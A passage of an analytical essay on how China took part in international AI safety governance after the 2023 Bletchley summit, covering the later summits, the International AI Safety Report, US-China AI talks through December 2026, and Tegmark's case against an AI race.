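### Reactions in November 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought an agreement with it impossible, and that "both were wrong". China's signature did disprove the claim that no agreement was possible. But Truss, who opposed the invitation, had predicted that Beijing would ignore whatever it signed, and one day after the Declaration nobody could know whether it would. Horsfall, who supported the invitation, conceded that Truss "may well be" right about that.

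Tegmark told the Guardian that the summit had made him more optimistic. Robert Trager, who directed an AI governance programme at Oxford, credited Britain with creating a lasting forum for broad discussion by inviting China instead of copying the G7 (University of Oxford, 2023). According to the less enthusiastic Blavatnik School of Government piece, the summit had passed the "Hippocratic oath test of doing no harm" and was much better than nothing. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* concluded that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones".

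Others thought the agreement was mostly symbolic. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who saw America and China coming together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees", since the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China". He suspected that Beijing might be joining safety talks to buy time for its own AI development. Trager answered in the same article that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without becoming friends, as America and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Drexel doubted that China would do the same. He said American diplomats had tried to keep climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry, but found that China kept using them as bargaining chips.

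## Did China's presence lead to cooperation on AI safety?

Henshall interviewed Drexel and Trager at the time of the Bletchley summit. Drexel doubted that America and China would cooperate on AI, while Trager thought the two countries could where they had a narrow common interest.

They also viewed the chip controls differently. Drexel suggested that China might cooperate more if its leaders concluded that the controls had made it impossible to keep up, because strict international safety rules would then slow the Americans down. Trager thought many in Washington hoped the controls would be enough to govern AI, and he saw "real reasons to question that". He expected later summits to be a useful forum alongside the G7 and direct talks between the two governments.

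### The later summits

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul, France hosted the third, and India hosted the fourth. China sent officials to all of them, but the group of governments that signed the main statement changed from summit to summit.

| Summit | Main statement | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
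| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

In Seoul, China took no part in the leaders' online session on 21 May, where ten countries and the EU issued a declaration. It attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the statement that 27 countries and the EU endorsed. The signatories went further than the Bletchley Declaration by agreeing to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. But one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined fifteen other companies in Seoul in promising to publish a plan for handling severe risks.

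Fifteen months after Sunak defended inviting China, China sent a more senior politician, the vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit and signed a statement that was mostly about access, openness and sustainability. Britain declined to sign because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

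More than eighty countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was voluntary and committed them to little. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

China signed the three broad statements but not the Seoul statement, which had the most specific plans for dangerous models. That single refusal is weak evidence that Beijing has a policy of signing only statements that require nothing of it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, which China signed.

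Much of the practical work still went on without China. China was not a member of the international network that government AI safety institutes formed in San Francisco in November 2024. Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

### The International AI Safety Report

China has been more steadily involved in the scientific report that ministers commissioned on the second day at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version for the Seoul summit, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. China nominated Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, to the first edition's panel of government-appointed advisers. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both Ditchley signatories, were among that edition's senior advisers.

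By nominating a panel member, the Chinese government accepted a process in which outside scientists assess the risks of AI, including loss of control. It did not necessarily agree with every finding, because the panel commented on drafts but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its contents. China also backed the second edition, while the United States declined to.

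Because the report recommends no policies, a government can support it without changing anything at home.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China began direct talks on AI separately from the Bletchley summit. Biden and Xi met in California two weeks after Bletchley, during the 2023 summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Trivium China's *Talking about talking about AI safety* (2024) traces the two governments' first official dialogue on AI to that meeting. They agreed to hold the dialogue when Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, visited China in April 2024, and officials met in Geneva that May.

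Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, said the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, as quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. But the Geneva meeting was the last official dialogue on AI for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, found this remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

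The former US diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues. Drexel had predicted something similar, although Kimmel does not blame only China. One narrow success in this period came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

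Donald Trump revived the official talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither side gave much detail about it over the summer.

### The September summit in Washington

The subject became more urgent that September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay announcing a precautionary slowdown of AI development. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips.

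On Monday 14 September, China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook". The harsh response is easier to understand given that Amodei was asking China to agree on a pace while US restrictions held it back. Tegmark had worried in 2023 that Beijing would see Western safety policy as a weapon, and Chinese officials and state media now said something similar about a proposal that included China. They also had an obvious interest in discrediting any argument for chip controls.

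Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, slowed his company's work in the same month. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI asked governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities. Both companies favoured cooperation with China on safety, but Amodei's call for a shared pace was more ambitious.

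Trump opposed stronger regulation because he thought it could let China overtake America. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University did not expect a formal agreement, and told ABC News that the two presidents only needed to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries. At a security conference in Beijing, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue.

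US and Chinese officials held preparatory talks in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators excluded chip export controls from the talks. China's commerce ministry called this round the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

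Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September, and the White House published the results late the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists two main commitments:

- a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November;
- a channel between the two governments for communicating about AI incidents.

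Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both, so the American account of what Xi had accepted is not the only one. The governments did not agree to slow development, test each other's models or limit what companies could build. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House said the two countries had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though Chinese officials still called the new forum an AI dialogue. Trump uses the term for AI in general, not just for the future systems that worry Tegmark, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that either government had adopted Tegmark's view of the danger.

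Xi said at the summit that AI should remain "always under human control". This was closer to Tegmark's concern than the Bletchley Declaration was, but Xi announced no limit on Chinese companies. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they placed on AI in global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

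### October to December 2026

Bessent described the American plans in more detail at a gala in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to cover ways of assessing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's foreign ministry had not listed those subjects in its public summary.

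A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced the date of the November exchange, who would staff the alert channel, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is a serious weakness because the channel is meant to prevent such mistakes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the two sides could start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information.

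Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten the chip restrictions, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

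The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of "major" military actions without defining them, and he did not explain how either country could check what the other's armed forces were doing. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

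Trump and Xi were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The US–China trade truce was to expire on 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

By early December, both predictions had proved partly right. Drexel was right that America and China would not cooperate deeply on AI. They had no common rules, and Washington had just moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. But he had expected China to let other disputes get in the way, and in September Beijing discussed AI risk even though chip controls were not up for negotiation. Other disputes could still get in the way, because the governments put the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations, where a quarrel over tariffs could easily disrupt it.

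The record also does not fit Drexel's idea that China would cooperate once it felt unable to keep up. ABC News reports that Chinese models had made major advances despite the chip controls, and Beijing agreed to talk anyway.

Trager was right that the two rivals could agree on narrow points, but his comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes their achievements look greater than they are. The treaty is binding and has inspectors, whereas the agreements on AI are promises to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in certain decisions.

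### Tegmark's case against racing China

Tegmark returned to the subject in October 2024 with an essay, *The Hopium Wars*, attacking what its supporters call the "entente" strategy. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies led by the United States would stay ahead of China, build very powerful AI first, use it to gain military superiority, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. Amodei had recommended a version of the strategy that month in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

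Tegmark's main objection was that nobody knows how to control an AI that outperforms people at every kind of work, and he expected companies to be able to build one before anyone learned how. The first country to succeed would then lose control of its AI, and its rivals would suffer too. He called this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because no country would win it.

He wanted each government to impose safety standards on its own companies instead, much as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could keep building "tool AI", controllable systems made for particular purposes. America and China would each impose standards out of self-interest, without having to trust the other, and could then press other countries to follow. Tegmark had told Albergotti something similar in 2023, but by 2024 he was using it to argue against a specific Western strategy.

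The best reply to Tegmark is that control may be difficult but achievable. The race would then have a winner, and it would matter a great deal whether that winner was a democracy. Beijing may also think the danger is smaller than Tegmark does, in which case American safety standards would slow only the Americans. Amodei raised this concern when he announced his slowdown in September 2026, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News.

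This is a strong objection to America slowing down alone. It is weaker against Tegmark's full proposal, in which both countries have standards, but he could not show that China would adopt standards strict enough to prevent a loss of control. By 2026 Amodei had moved closer to Tegmark's position and wanted to agree with China on the pace of AI development. He still wanted America to stay ahead during negotiations, which is pointless by Tegmark's reasoning if the race would end in everyone's death.

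In April 2025 Tegmark helped organise a conference in Singapore, where researchers from America, China and elsewhere drew up a shared list of priorities for safety research. That October FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Chinese scientists were among those who signed. The statement does not name any country, which is consistent with Tegmark's view that the danger is the same whoever builds the system.

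### What came from Bletchley, and what did not

The later summits and the International AI Safety Report came directly from Bletchley. China was among the countries that founded both, so Chinese officials attended the summits and a Chinese nominee advised on the report. The Chinese safety association's link to Bletchley is less certain. Its founders launched it at one of the summits, and it gave foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, but Chinese researchers were already working on these risks before November 2023.

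The official talks between America and China probably owe little to Bletchley. Biden and Xi agreed to them two weeks later, at a meeting their governments had spent months preparing. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* mentions that both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which may have made AI risk easier to raise. But the talks lapsed for two years while the summits continued. They resumed because Trump and Xi chose to resume them, and Bessent negotiated the details alongside tariffs. Berkowitz and Xinhua present the September agreement as an outcome of Xi's visit, and neither mentions the summits.

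Unofficial contacts began even earlier. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University started a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The scientists' meeting at Ditchley Park also took place before the summit.

China would have had other places to promote its ideas if Sunak had not invited it. Xi had launched his Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley, and in July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. Excluding China would probably have made the most difference to the science report. Bengio could still have recruited Chinese academics as advisers, but Beijing would have had little reason to nominate an expert to a panel created by a summit it had been shut out of.
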